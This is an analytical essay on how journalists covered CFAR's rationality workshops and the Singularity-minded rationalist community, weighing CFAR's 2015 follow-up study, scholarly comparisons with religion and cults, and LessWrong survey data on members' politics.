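Jennifer Kahn's "The Happiness Code" appeared in *The New York Times Magazine* on 17 January 2016. Frank had included a CFAR workshop in nine months of reporting, but Kahn made the workshop her main subject and took part in it. This description of her article is based on passages quoted by SFist, a San Francisco news site, and by readers on LessWrong. The details of the teaching, prices and results come mostly from CFAR's own documents.

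### A house in San Leandro

CFAR had packed 48 people into one house in San Leandro, near Oakland: 36 participants, six staff and six volunteers. Some slept on twin mattresses across the floor. Kahn asked Matt O'Brien, a product manager at the brain-training company Lumosity, whether he minded. O'Brien looked puzzled, then explained that he already lived with 20 housemates. Conditions had been like this from the start. In *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, its announcement for 2013, CFAR joked that sleeping "in a dogpile on the living room builds character".

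The scene that got the most attention showed an exercise called comfort-zone expansion, in which people deliberately do something that makes them uneasy. In SFist's retelling, one man put his hand in a pan of curry and another took off his shirt and wore a sign reading "touch me". CFAR's *Sample Schedule*, which describes the current workshop, explains the reasoning. Participants can choose to design a small experiment, such as singing in public or asking a stranger for something, and compare what happens with what they expected. Someone who has avoided strangers for years because they might be hostile gets some evidence about whether they are. Therapists use much the same method to treat anxiety.

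Julia Galef told Kahn that many people think being rational means acting like Spock and ignoring emotion, and that CFAR had found this did not work. She wanted to bring people's quick, instinctive thinking into harmony with their slower, deliberate thinking. One organiser said they were trying to invent "parkour for the mind". A participant said that self-help was "just the gateway" and that the real goal was to "save the world".

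Kahn was less friendly to Yudkowsky, whose institute shared an office with CFAR in Berkeley. She wrote that he had left school after eighth grade, had written openly about polyamory and blogged at length about an AI that might end civilisation, then added, "Despite this, CFAR's sessions have become popular." She also called him "compulsive and rather grandiose", and supported this by quoting his statements that he would not be surprised if tomorrow were "the Final Dawn" and that his efforts could mean life or death for most of humanity.

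A reader pointed out in the LessWrong thread *“The Happiness Code”—New York Times on CFAR* that both quotations dated from 2001 or earlier. Yudkowsky was then in his early twenties at most, and CFAR would not exist for another decade. He still thought in 2016 that AI might kill everyone, so Kahn did not invent that view. But the quotations show how he talked as a very young man, and readers of the 2016 article would have assumed that he still expected the end as soon as tomorrow.

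### Mockery, approval and est

The LessWrong member who posted the article called it "mostly quite positive" but noted some eye-rolling about Yudkowsky, MIRI, cryonics and polyamory. The thread drew twelve comments, far fewer than the thread about Tiku's story. One began "Sweet! We made the New York Times!" Another reader thought Yudkowsky had made himself look bad. A third laughed out loud at the participant who had ended a conversation with Kahn by saying "I will allow you to disengage" and giving a courtly bow.

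SFist had already published its response on 14 January. It told CFAR's customers to stop paying, described the teaching as cognitive science mixed with self-help and "a dash of religion", and judged it about as scientific as Scientology. It also noted with amusement that one person present worked for Lumosity, which had just agreed to pay $2 million to the Federal Trade Commission over unfounded claims that its games improved the mind. The post ended by recommending the Esalen Institute in Big Sur instead, because "at least that place is cool". The writer had no information about the workshops beyond Kahn's article, and used the word "maybe" both times the post suggested a scam.

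In HuffPost's *Fortune 500's biggest gamble*, a technology entrepreneur praised CFAR's approach but admitted to having no experience of CFAR. The entrepreneur proposed that companies use software to correct managers' hiring decisions instead of sending staff to four-day workshops.

According to a LessWrong member who went through the *Times* comments, the workshop reminded some readers of est, while others balked at the price or saw no difference from cognitive behavioural therapy. Werner Erhard, a former salesman, ran est (Erhard Seminars Training) from 1971 to 1984. A couple of hundred strangers spent two weekends in a hotel ballroom, with long hours and few breaks, while a trainer berated them and promised that their lives would change. Graduates came under pressure to bring their friends. Erhard replaced est with a milder course, the Forum, which was the forerunner of today's Landmark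 Forum.

Reporters have been signing up for such courses since the 1970s, and their articles tend to follow the same pattern. The writer arrives sceptical, notes the fee and the hours, watches strangers weep, perhaps feels something too, and goes home unsure what to make of it. Laura McClure's 2009 *Mother Jones* article on the Landmark Forum was headlined "42 Hours, $500, 65 Breakdowns". Kahn's material fit the genre, with its shared house, its price and participants doing odd things in front of each other.

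The LessWrong member said the workshop resembled est because it was so intense, and noted that CFAR did not try to sell people further courses. That is a large difference, since pressure to recruit and re-enrol was one of the main complaints against est. The member wondered whether a series of six-hour days would seem less alarming.

CFAR now tells applicants to expect more than twelve hours a day of classes and conversation, and warns that people with high anxiety or a lot of current stress may find the workshop "overwhelming or destabilizing".

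### The classes and the price

CFAR teaches trigger-action planning, in which a person picks a definite cue and attaches a small action to it, such as taking out the rubbish when putting on a coat, so that the habit does not depend on remembering. CFAR adapted this from what psychologists call implementation intentions. Reference class forecasting, which comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, means predicting how long a project will take from how long similar projects took. A class on the "inner simulator" trains people to consult their gut expectations and to know when to distrust them. *Why CFAR?*, a fundraising post of December 2013, gives the example of asking whether your mother will actually enjoy the potted plant you are thinking of giving her. In "finding cruxes", participants look for a reason behind a belief which, if false, would change their minds about it.

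CFAR says other techniques came from less formal sources, including its staff's own failures, attempts to help friends and family, and a long study of how Andrew Critch solved a problem with his motivation. SFist's description of cognitive science mixed with self-help is therefore fairly close to CFAR's own. Good experiments on one component, such as implementation intentions, cannot establish that a four-day workshop combining all of them will help anyone much.

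The price in Kahn's article was $3,900, the same as in 2013. According to *Why CFAR?*, CFAR then had five full-time employees, each paid $3,500 a month before tax, and essentially no savings. It expected to clear about $25,000 on each Bay Area workshop, which went towards its other costs. The fact that nobody was getting rich is evidence against a swindle, though the staff could have sincerely sold workshops that did not work. CFAR later tried charging nothing. *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* explained that the organisers wanted to get away from the attitude of "Hey we're offering you a product". Today CFAR charges between $1,900 and $4,900 depending on income, which covers food, a bed, a 200-page handbook and four coaching calls, and it offers a full refund to anyone dissatisfied.

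Participants have rated the workshops highly. When CFAR asked them in 2013 whether they were glad they had come, their answers averaged 9.3 out of 10, and CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops* gives a later figure of 9.2. Participants might be glad they came even if the workshop didn't improve their reasoning.

### From a weekend to a year

Kahn was well placed to find out what the instructors taught, whether they bullied anyone, how they answered awkward questions and what sort of people had paid to be there, which she could not have learned from a questionnaire. But a workshop in habits and planning is supposed to change what people do at home and at work months later, and she could not see that in San Leandro. Watching her own behavior would not have settled the question either, because she had come to write an article, while most of the others wanted something in their lives to change.

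Participants who wrote about the workshops a year later could judge this better. Kuhn, who attended in May 2013, used to forget appointments and leave important tasks until too late. A year after the workshop, he hardly ever did, thanks to a system of reminders and weekly reviews based on its advice. *The January 2013 CFAR workshop* also reports a large and lasting benefit, but warns that its writer lived in Berkeley and so had many further chances to stay in touch with CFAR and the rationalists. Neither participant could know what the year would have been like without the workshop, and people who got nothing from a workshop have less reason to write about it.

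A study can provide better evidence by asking everyone the same questions before and after the workshop, including those with nothing to report, and by comparing them with similar people who did not attend. In the LessWrong thread about Kahn's article, one reader urged CFAR to publish its success rates. CFAR had posted a study of this kind, though without a comparison group, on LessWrong on 12 December 2015, five weeks before the article's date.

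### The 2015 follow-up study

*2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) surveyed people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Keys was a research associate at CFAR. About a week before their workshop, 196 people filled in the first questionnaire, and 135 of them (69 per cent) filled in the second. The gap between the questionnaires averaged 361 days and ranged from 190 to 564. The average participant was 26.8 years old.

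Keys gave each change as an effect size, *d*, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. With a *d* of 0.3, the average participant's score after the workshop would be at about the 62nd percentile of the scores before it. A positive *d* always means an improvement.

| Area | Statistically significant change (*d*) | No significant change (*d*) |
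|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; life satisfaction 0.17; satisfaction with romantic life 0.15 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; belief in one's ability to solve problems 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; belief that one can change 0.07; openness 0.01; perfectionism −0.07 |
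| Behaviour | Emotions help more than they hinder 0.41; rate of finding useful techniques 0.34 | Reasoning puzzle 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
| Productivity | Effective approach to projects 0.45; motivation while working 0.24 | Efficiency 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so the people who answered did describe themselves differently a year later. For instance, they said they found a useful new technique every 59 days instead of every 98.

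The study is weakest on reasoning. Keys included tests of four common errors, but gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody would see it twice. This made the groups so small that three of the errors did not show up, even before the workshop. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34 per cent got it right, and afterwards 43 per cent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

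The two largest improvements are the least trustworthy. Both were on questions that CFAR wrote itself, about planning projects and whether emotions are helpful. Keys pointed out that the workshop teaches people that it is good to plan for obstacles and get their emotions on their side, so they might have learned which answer was better without changing what they did. Income and hours worked, which are harder to bias in this way, did not change.

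CFAR's study also had no control group. Keys explained that a randomised one would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the workshop made participants more satisfied with their romantic lives. Satisfaction rose mainly because more of them had partners, 67 per cent compared with 58 before. Those in relationships were almost exactly as content as before. The $3,900 workshop may have given some participants the confidence to ask someone out, but people in their twenties also find partners without such help.

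Keys tried to rule out other explanations. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age, far less than the 0.24 he found. If people were all steadily maturing, those who answered after a longer gap should have improved more, but they had not. People may also have signed up at a low point and then recovered, which could have taken much less than 190 days. Keys's only evidence on this was the opinions of five colleagues, who leaned very slightly towards thinking that people arrive at a high point but stressed that they were guessing. He had better evidence about the people who never answered. Extra chasing raised the response rate to 88 per cent for two of the workshops, and their average improvement was the same as for the whole sample.

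CFAR had run one randomised trial, in 2012, with 15 applicants admitted and 17 controls. According to *Why CFAR?*, income, happiness and exercise showed no visible rise a year later, but emotional stability and confidence in solving problems improved. Both also improved in the larger study, so they are probably CFAR's best-supported results. The trial's failure to find an effect on happiness is weak evidence against one, because 32 people are far too few to detect a change as small as 0.19.

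Keys was also surveying two friends of each participant, before the workshop and a year after, to get evidence beyond participants' views of themselves, and promised to report the results. When Sempere later reviewed the evidence on CFAR to help judge ESPR, a related summer programme, he relied mainly on the 2015 study.

CFAR became more interested in whether its alumni did good in the world. In May 2016 it surveyed them again, and staff read each person's answers to decide whether that person was now on a high-impact path, whether this path was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. By this count, 18 per cent had increased their expected impact. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a later LessWrong post, objected that the measure depended on people's memories and could not be compared with anything else. Keys replied there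 that he saw the standard psychological scales mainly as a "sanity check" on whether the workshop was doing something. Their results came too late and were too noisy for an instructor to judge whether a new version of a class was better than the old one, so for that CFAR, like Kahn, relied largely on impressions from the room.

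## The comparison with religion

The comparison with religion was already old when SFist's writer found "a dash of religion" in the CFAR workshop, and American readers were familiar with predictions of the end of the world. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41 per cent of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050, five years after Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity.

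A writer who compares the Singularity with religion may mean that the beliefs resemble religious ones, that people hold them on faith, or that the group works like a cult. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, astronomers' prediction that the sun will swallow the earth resembles a religious apocalypse but is based on good physics, and a group devoted to a diet can work like a cult without having beliefs that resemble religious ones.

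### Likeness, faith and control

*The Verge*'s headline "Rapture of the nerds" claims only that the singularity story resembles a religious one. A writer can show this just by pointing to what the two stories share, such as a sudden end to the present world, rescue for some of the people in it, and life without death. "Rapture of the nerds" was already a standard joke. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of the academic debate, lists it among the ways critics mocked the prediction of superintelligence by about 2045. Aleteia's *the prophet of silicon valley* (2013) made a similar comparison by calling Kurzweil the prophet of transhumanism.

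Showing that people hold a belief on faith requires evidence of what reasons they give, how sure they are, and what would change their minds. Frank wrote in *Harper's* that Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky "take it on faith" that capitalism will bring abundance, but that is a claim about their economic views. When Frank talked with Benja about AI, Benja gave odds and admitted doubts, which is evidence against the charge of faith on that subject.

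Whether a group is a cult depends on the power held over its members, so a reporter would have to find out whether they can question the leader, keep their outside friends and their money, and leave without punishment. The articles seldom alleged such control outright. Horgan used "cult" to criticize reasoning, not anyone's control over members, and Popper rejected the word for the Institute. Some of the most relevant early evidence was on LessWrong, where members openly objected when Yudkowsky removed the link to Tiku's story, and he let the link return. This is evidence that members could question him, but it is weaker evidence about people who worked for the Institute or lived with colleagues, because they had more to lose than the website's readers.

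In *Theologies of Information*, an essay for the art magazine *Cabinet*, Wiley (2017) compares Kurzweil's six epochs of evolution with the six stages described by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected the universe to end in a divine consciousness. The stages match closely. Wiley finds it telling that Kurzweil never mentions Teilhard in the six hundred pages of *The Singularity Is Near*, and concludes that the forecast comes from theology and not from reasoning about what is likely. But Kurzweil could have borrowed the outline and still have good arguments for it, and Wiley doesn't examine the arguments he gives.

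### What "cult" came to mean after Jonestown

Sociologists of religion can use "cult" neutrally for any new religious group. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) predicts that some novel cults "will become the established denominations of the future". Magazine readers are unlikely to understand the word as neutral.

*Time* and *Newsweek* had run critical stories about cults since the Manson murders of 1969, according to a memoir in VQR, a literary quarterly. The stories became darker and more numerous after November 1978, when 918 people died in the murders and mass suicide of Jim Jones's Peoples Temple, most of them at Jonestown in Guyana. Jonathan Z. Smith, a historian of religion, complained that the press had reported the number and condition of the bodies but that "almost no attempt was made to gain any interpretive framework". Television reports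 and memoirs by former members followed. The deaths of the Branch Davidians and of Heaven's Gate members in the 1990s kept cults in the news, and they later became a common subject of streaming documentaries.

These stories have regular ingredients: a preposterous theology, odd clothes, too much sex or too little, and an eccentric leader who thought of it all. A reporter who knows the genre will notice such things anywhere. Tiku's description of cuddle piles and Frank's of Yudkowsky's grimaces fit the genre well, but neither is evidence that anyone controlled anyone else.

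The memoir also offers relevant evidence, because it describes how a group treated someone who questioned its founder. The writer joined a meditation group in Los Angeles in 2009 and went to a retreat with the founder. When her friend asked him why they needed to be so high, he told the room that the friend did not love the group's god enough, and the others jeered. As the two women left, a member ran after them to say they were making the biggest mistake of their lives. The closest parallel in Farman's report from the 2009 Summit is Vassar's rebuke for anthropomorphism, which was an ordinary disagreement.

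At first the writer told friends that a man had tricked her into joining. As she wrote, she remembered her own motives, including the hope of going out with him. Even though she had been there, her first account had followed a familiar plot that left those motives out.

### Geraci and apocalyptic AI

Scholars of religion made the comparison more carefully than the reporters did. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) drew mainly on four popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and found in them the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. The second and third columns of the table summarise his comparison, and the last adds the Singularity Institute's position.

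| | Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil | The Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit what minds can learn, and then die | An AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone |
| What brings the change | God | Evolution and accelerating technology | Whoever builds a self-improving AI |
| Is the outcome fixed? | Yes | Yes | No, it depends on the AI's goals |
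| What happens to people | They live for ever in glorified bodies in a new kingdom | They copy their minds into machines and live for ever in cyberspace | They die, or the AI acts on what they would want if they knew more |

The first two positions match closely, even on raising the dead. Moravec and Kurzweil hope to simulate dead people in enough detail for the simulations to count as the same people. The Institute's position fits less well because, although it also includes a superhuman power and an all-or-nothing ending, the Institute does not promise anyone a happy ending.

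Some theologians thought the comparison with religion had limits, even for Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson later wrote that Noreen Herzfeld had granted in 2002 that digital technology might offer some of what religions promise, but found that its advocates' views conflicted with most of what Christians mean by transcendence.

Geraci also thought that Western hopes for AI took this form because of the influence of Christianity and Judaism, and he offered Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in objects as well as people, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. Japanese writers on robotics had their own religious ideas, in which robots could take part in the sacred without anyone escaping into a machine. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion, and Geraci called his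 work on Japan a tentative first step.

Geraci's conclusion that transhumanism is a religious movement depends on a definition he borrowed from the historian David Chidester, for whom religion is the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily meets that definition, but an argument about the rights of apes might too. Calling something a religion in this sense does not imply that anyone believes it without evidence. Geraci said that his concern with transhumanism's public influence held whether or not its predictions came true.

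Geraci cited Amarnath Amarasingam, who had argued in 2008 that futurology was a new religious movement because it had charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and an idea of salvation. Psychoanalysis and Marxism have had all three, so these features are better at identifying movements with large ambitions than at identifying religions. Amarasingam assumed that the futurists' forecasts would come true, rather than trying to refute them, and asked how well the movement would then compete with older religions for followers. He thought it could compete if the science worked. On that assumption the believers would be right, so the comparison with religion could hardly count against them.

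Geraci's survey of the press includes magazine articles that treated the comparison differently. A *Rolling Stone* profile of Kurzweil in February 2009 quoted several of his opponents. After a 2010 visit to Singularity University, *Popular Science* described the participants as not "cultish" but "stunningly sane brainiacs out to change the world", though a favorable impression from a visit is no better a test of whether a group is a cult than an unfavorable one.

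### Hughes on inevitability and politics

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, wrote about the movement as an insider. He had spoken at the 2007 Summit and ran the IEET, which he had founded with Bostrom. He argues that people have always imagined a world without death or want. Religions promised it through a messiah or a coming Buddha, and Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and Godwin then promised it through reason and science. Hughes calls the expectation of such a world millennialism and presents transhumanism as its modern form. He counts himself among the heirs to this tradition and does not consider the ancestry shameful.

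Hughes was much harder on people who expected the Singularity, whom he called a "millennialist spinoff sect". He argued that most of them thought technology would advance whatever people did, just as history moves towards its end in prophecy, and he cited Kurzweil's claim that progress had continued unhindered through wars and depressions. On this view, nobody needs governments or mass movements to bring about the future, which he thought partly explained why the idea appealed to libertarians.

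The argument about inevitability works for Kurzweil but not for the Institute. Hughes half acknowledged this when he described the Institute's members as believing that a small group of programmers could decide between catastrophe and paradise. So he criticized the Institute on other grounds, calling it the "messianic" version of the movement and its plan to build a protective AI "a form of magical thinking". To support that, he would have had to show that nobody could build such a machine, or that the Institute had no idea how it might work. The article does neither, and refers readers to an earlier chapter of his. His political objection that the plan leaves most people with nothing to do, which Frank shared, is stronger.

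Hughes had a stake in the quarrel. He belonged to the left, and he reported that libertarians and Singularitarians had pushed it off the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2009. But he also supplied some of the best figures against the simplest form of the comparison with religion. In a 2007 survey of the association, which had about 5,000 members, more than nine in ten said they expected progress to come from human effort, not divine intervention. Two thirds were atheists, agnostics or otherwise non-religious, and 8 per cent were Christians. Only a minority of transhumanists expected the Singularity by 2050.

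He also reprinted a Wikipedia passage, probably written by a believer, that lists differences between the Singularity and the Rapture. According to the passage, the Singularity's outcome is uncertain and depends on human action, insiders get no privileges, and there is no revenge on unbelievers. The part about uncertainty fits Yudkowsky's views but not Kurzweil's. Hughes disputed the part about insiders, because he thought most believers expected to be among the lucky ones who merged with the machines. Roko's basilisk did involve revenge, though as a thought experiment and not as a doctrine.

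### Bringsjord and the charge of faith

Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher and logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, set out to prove that belief in the Singularity is a matter of faith. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) consider belief in events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time, such as the resurrection of Jesus. They divide believers into rationalists, who have a valid deductive argument whose premises are at least probable; empiricists, who rely on direct perception; and fideists, who believe with little or no evidence. They find that neither argument nor perception supports the claim that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century. They conclude that those who believe the claim are fideists, but not that it is false.

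Nobody can perceive the future, so every forecast fails the empiricist test and can be justified only by argument. The authors favour the strictest kind of rationalism, which requires a proof from premises that are certain. One of their own examples of a distant event is a vast part of California falling into the Pacific after an earthquake. A geologist who expected a great earthquake there within a century would have no such proof, so the authors would have to classify the geologist as a fideist, like Kierkegaard.

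Their weaker standard, which requires only probable premises, is a fairer test of the Singularity. The argument they had in mind comes from I. J. Good, and David Chalmers had recently restated it. *The Singularity*, Chalmers's reply to 26 commentaries, gives it three premises. The first is that people will build an AI as intelligent as themselves. The second is that, if they do, there will soon be an AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that, if there is, there will soon be one as far above the most intelligent humans as those humans are above mice. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop, prevents it. Chalmers allows centuries for the whole sequence.

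If each step has a 70 per cent chance, given the one before, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Someone who accepted those figures would think that the Singularity would probably not happen, but could still think it urgent to prepare for it. Chalmers reckons that even a 1 per cent chance within a century would justify at least a hundred people thinking hard about it. The case for an organisation like the Institute therefore requires a much weaker belief than the one Bringsjord and his co-authors attack. Their criticism applies more to people who were certain of the outcome or named a year, as Yudkowsky did in 1996 when, as a teenager, he predicted 2021.

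In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an earlier summary of the argument, Bringsjord and Bringsjord also wrote in 2011 that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of any computing machine" that tries to communicate in ordinary language. They counted this as evidence against the Singularity. Chatbots now converse far better than any toddler. If the failure of machines was evidence against the prediction, their success must be some evidence for it. This shows that evidence can bear on the belief, though it does not prove that an intelligence explosion is coming.

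### Judging the prediction by its reasons

A short reply to the comparison with religion is that a resemblance between two stories is not evidence for or against either one. A flood forecast resembles the story of Noah, but people living by the river still have good reason to check the water level.

That reply is right about truth but slightly neglects believers' motives. People who badly want to live forever may accept a poor argument that they will, so an argument's appeal to an old hope is a reason to check it twice. This applies more to Kurzweil's promises than to a prediction that everyone may die, although feeling that you are among the few who can prevent it is attractive too. Chalmers noticed another limit to the comparison when he looked at the theological forerunners that one commentator had collected. They resemble Yudkowsky's argument in their ending, but very few include its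 central step, machines that design better machines.

Some critics did argue about that step. In a chapter called *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, Plebe and Perconti reasoned that each advance in imitating the mind uncovers further problems. Their example was artificial vision, where progress on one function of the brain kept opening new fields of research on others. They therefore expected the pursuit of general intelligence to slow down. They added that no artificial system had yet designed a new algorithm, which was a fair objection in 2012, but artificial systems have since done so. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepted that change was accelerating and that superintelligence would come, but denied that there would be any sudden break. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* calls his view a powerful counterargument.

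Bringsjord also tried to refute the argument itself, using the theory of computation. He held that ordinary computers could never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class, so they could never reach superintelligence. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room within it for intelligence greater than Einstein's. Unlike the phrase "rapture of the nerds", this exchange gives readers arguments they can evaluate.

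### The believers' own vocabulary

Reporters could draw on religious language that transhumanists already used. Geraci quotes Kurzweil calling his work a "spiritual quest" and notes that Kurzweil wrote of the need for a new religion. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke photograph of Kurzweil as a street prophet announcing the end. *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion* (Jordan, 2006) discusses how one might design transhumanist religions. In 2006, the Mormon Transhumanist Association, one of the larger groups in the movement, published a point-by-point comparison of the Singularity and the Mormon Millennium and welcomed the similarities.

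None of these people spoke for the Institute. Yudkowsky's own remarks, such as his early talk of the "Final Dawn", were more grandiose than devout, and Vassar compared his task to founding the Catholic Church. Such remarks are fair material for a profile, but they are weaker evidence of faith, because anyone who had concluded, for good reasons or bad, that a machine might kill everybody would find it hard to sound modest about trying to prevent it.

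### Cade Metz and the rationalists in 2025

Cade Metz, a technology reporter for *The New York Times*, was writing a book about the rationalists when he put the comparison to three people who had known the group from within. One of them, Zack Davis, who had met Vassar at a gathering after the 2008 Summit, published the emails and a transcript of a conversation on 2 October 2025. Vassar and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, also took part.

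Davis had objected by email that religion could not explain why Yudkowsky had built a lasting community and Kurzweil had not. He argued that Kurzweil's visions were a better match for a "techno-religion", so if religious appeal were the cause, Kurzweil should have been the one to succeed. Davis thought that Yudkowsky had succeeded because his writing on reasoning made sense to people trained in science and technology. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because Kurzweil lacked a community that met every week and argued, which is something religions also have. He did have bestselling books, backing from Google and more than 1,200 applicants for the first 40 places at Singularity University.

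Davis also admitted that he had once made the comparison himself. In 2005, aged 17, he wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were "a lot like religious stories of salvation", only more plausible. He now considered this an educated layman's mistaken first reaction, since the right concepts for a new phenomenon would not look much like humanity's old fears and fantasies. The same reasoning can be used against some of his friends, because it implies that a forecast closely resembling an old fantasy may have been drawn from the wrong source.

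In conversation, Metz asked why members made the analogy among themselves but were upset when he quoted an outsider making it, and then asked where the analogy failed. Taylor used the example of Mormonism, which also has beliefs about space and the future of humanity. She thought that Mormons called their group a religion because they did not want to defend those beliefs in academic debate, whereas rationalists were willing to argue from premises that scientists accept. She offered no evidence about Mormons' motives, and some religious thinkers also meet her test, which she did not intend. Bringsjord and his co-authors name Leibniz and Paley among the Christians who thought that belief needed arguments. Willingness to argue is a good sign, but we still have to judge the quality of the arguments.

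Davis suggested opening the group's central text, Yudkowsky's Sequences, to see whether it appealed to experiments and reasoning or to divine revelation. Metz replied that parts of it seemed almost mystical and that its readers debated what it meant. Davis agreed that debating the meaning of a canonical text was like religion. Taylor agreed about the mysticism and mentioned Yudkowsky's "virtue of the Void".

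They also argued about probability, which bears on the charge of faith. Metz said a brick might fall on his head when he left home, and asked for the chance that AI would kill him that day. Taylor assumed superintelligence would arrive at a random time in the next hundred years, which gives about a 1 in 36,500 chance of its arriving on any given day. She would then multiply that by the chance that it kills people. Metz objected that bricks exist and this AI might not. Davis answered that the particular brick falling at that particular moment was just as hypothetical.

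Davis was right that people can put odds on things that have never happened. But Taylor's calculation assumes that superintelligence will come within a century, which is what Metz doubted. If there were a 10 per cent chance of it coming at all, the answer would be a tenth as large. The calculation is useful for showing where they disagreed, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

Vassar did not want to calculate. He said the danger was obvious to any child, and that no one can explain to someone why a thing is obvious until they have thought it through. Metz could reasonably have taken this for faith. But Taylor, at the same table, gave reasons and estimates for a similar conclusion, so a single verdict on how "the rationalists" hold their beliefs would have been wrong about one of them.

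Taylor gave the most serious evidence on whether the group was a cult. She recalled that around 2016 and 2017 people around her talked as if they had to modify their own minds for a special mission to save the world. One of two senior figures, she was not sure which, told her that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally. This is one person's memory of a few years, but it describes a leader's standing among people who worked near him, which no reporter at a Summit could have observed. She also mentioned that Yudkowsky had recently admitted being wrong to expect AI to shoot past the human range as soon as it reached it. Davis was less impressed with Yudkowsky, and complained that he and others now thought it naive to expect them to explain their contradictions.

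People in the community kept telling Metz that they would not talk to him, and he cited this as "cult-like behavior", though three rationalists were sitting with him at the time. Vassar said that people were reacting to hostility. A simpler explanation than a cult was that many rationalists blamed Metz for revealing the identity of the author of the blog Slate Star Codex, and some had criticised Davis for speaking to him at all.

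Near the end, Davis said that Vassar had tried in 2009 to make people saner, and regretted "the doomsday cult it turned into". He immediately added that the doomsday was still real. Metz asked why it had become a doomsday cult. "No! You don't get to do that!" said Vassar. Davis pointed out that Metz was quoting him. But Metz had left out the qualification, and Davis spent much of the remaining time trying to restore it.

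## The articles checked against surveys, accounts and later events

Many of the articles' claims about politics, dates, money and the prospects for AI can now be checked, but a magazine article cannot settle whether Yudkowsky's readers held their beliefs on faith.

### "Apocalyptic libertarians"

The subtitle of Frank's article can be checked against LessWrong's yearly reader surveys. Of the 1,636 people who answered the 2013 survey, the one Frank used, 580 chose "liberal" as their politics, 502 "socialist", 437 "libertarian", 64 "conservative" and 11 "communist". On another question, which offered a longer list of labels, there were 52 anarchists and 40 reactionaries, whom Frank described at length.

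Libertarians had made up a larger share of the respondents in earlier years, though they were never the largest group.

| Survey | Liberal | Socialist | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 34.5% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| 2012 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| 2013 | 35.5% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| 2014 | 27.7% | 38.9% ("social democratic") | 25.2% |

Respondents' views on policy fit these labels. On a scale from 1 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable), the 2013 averages were 3.8 for a basic income, 3.2 for the minimum wage and 3.1 for taxes. Frank had presented giving everyone an equal share of a new currency as an alternative to the rationalists' hopes, but the survey suggests that many rationalists would have liked the idea.

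An obvious weakness of the survey is that its sample wasn't random. Anyone who visited the site during the 40 days could answer, so the results describe people who chose to fill in a long questionnaire, some of whom were joking. Several respondents filled the box for the year of the Singularity with nines, which put the average date more than a hundred billion years away until the organisers removed such answers.

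Self-selection of this kind could have made libertarians look either more or less common than they were, but it would have to be very strong for the subtitle to be right. Libertarians could have been a majority of the readership only if everyone else was more than two and a half times as likely as libertarians to answer.

"Apocalyptic" is a little more accurate. After joke answers were removed, the median respondent expected the Singularity in 2089, and only a quarter expected it by 2060. Most therefore didn't see it as imminent, but 233 people named unfriendly AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe that would kill most of humanity, a large number for a danger most people in 2013 had never heard of.

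A more serious problem is that the survey covered LessWrong readers, while Frank was writing about people he had met, mostly around San Francisco. Four fifths of the respondents had no in-person contact with other readers. Only 105 had attended a full CFAR workshop, and the published results do not give their politics separately. The respondents could therefore be mostly on the left even if the people at the Rose Garden Inn were not.

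Some LessWrong members made a better case for the subtitle than Harper's did. One argued that most of the liberals and socialists in the survey did nothing in politics that mattered, whereas Thiel did. This is a fair point, because a donor can decide which organisations survive, and answering a survey gives a reader no such power. Another member had the impression that the leaders were more libertarian than the readers, and named Yudkowsky and Vassar, but offered little evidence. The argument about Thiel justifies an article about a libertarian's influence on the rationalists, but not a subtitle that puts the reporter "among" libertarians, which implies that most of the people there were libertarians.

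A third member thought publicising the survey would change nothing. He reasoned that reporters notice even a few libertarians because they are unusual, while no journalist had remarked on the near-total absence of conservatives. Conservatives made up 3.9 per cent of respondents in 2013, arguably the stranger result for a site whose readers were mostly American.

### Accurate figures, misleading impressions

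Frank copied the survey's numbers carefully and made only one trivial slip. He listed the feared catastrophes "in descending order" but put natural pandemics, with 145 votes, ahead of economic or political collapse, with 175. He had apparently followed the order of the printed results.

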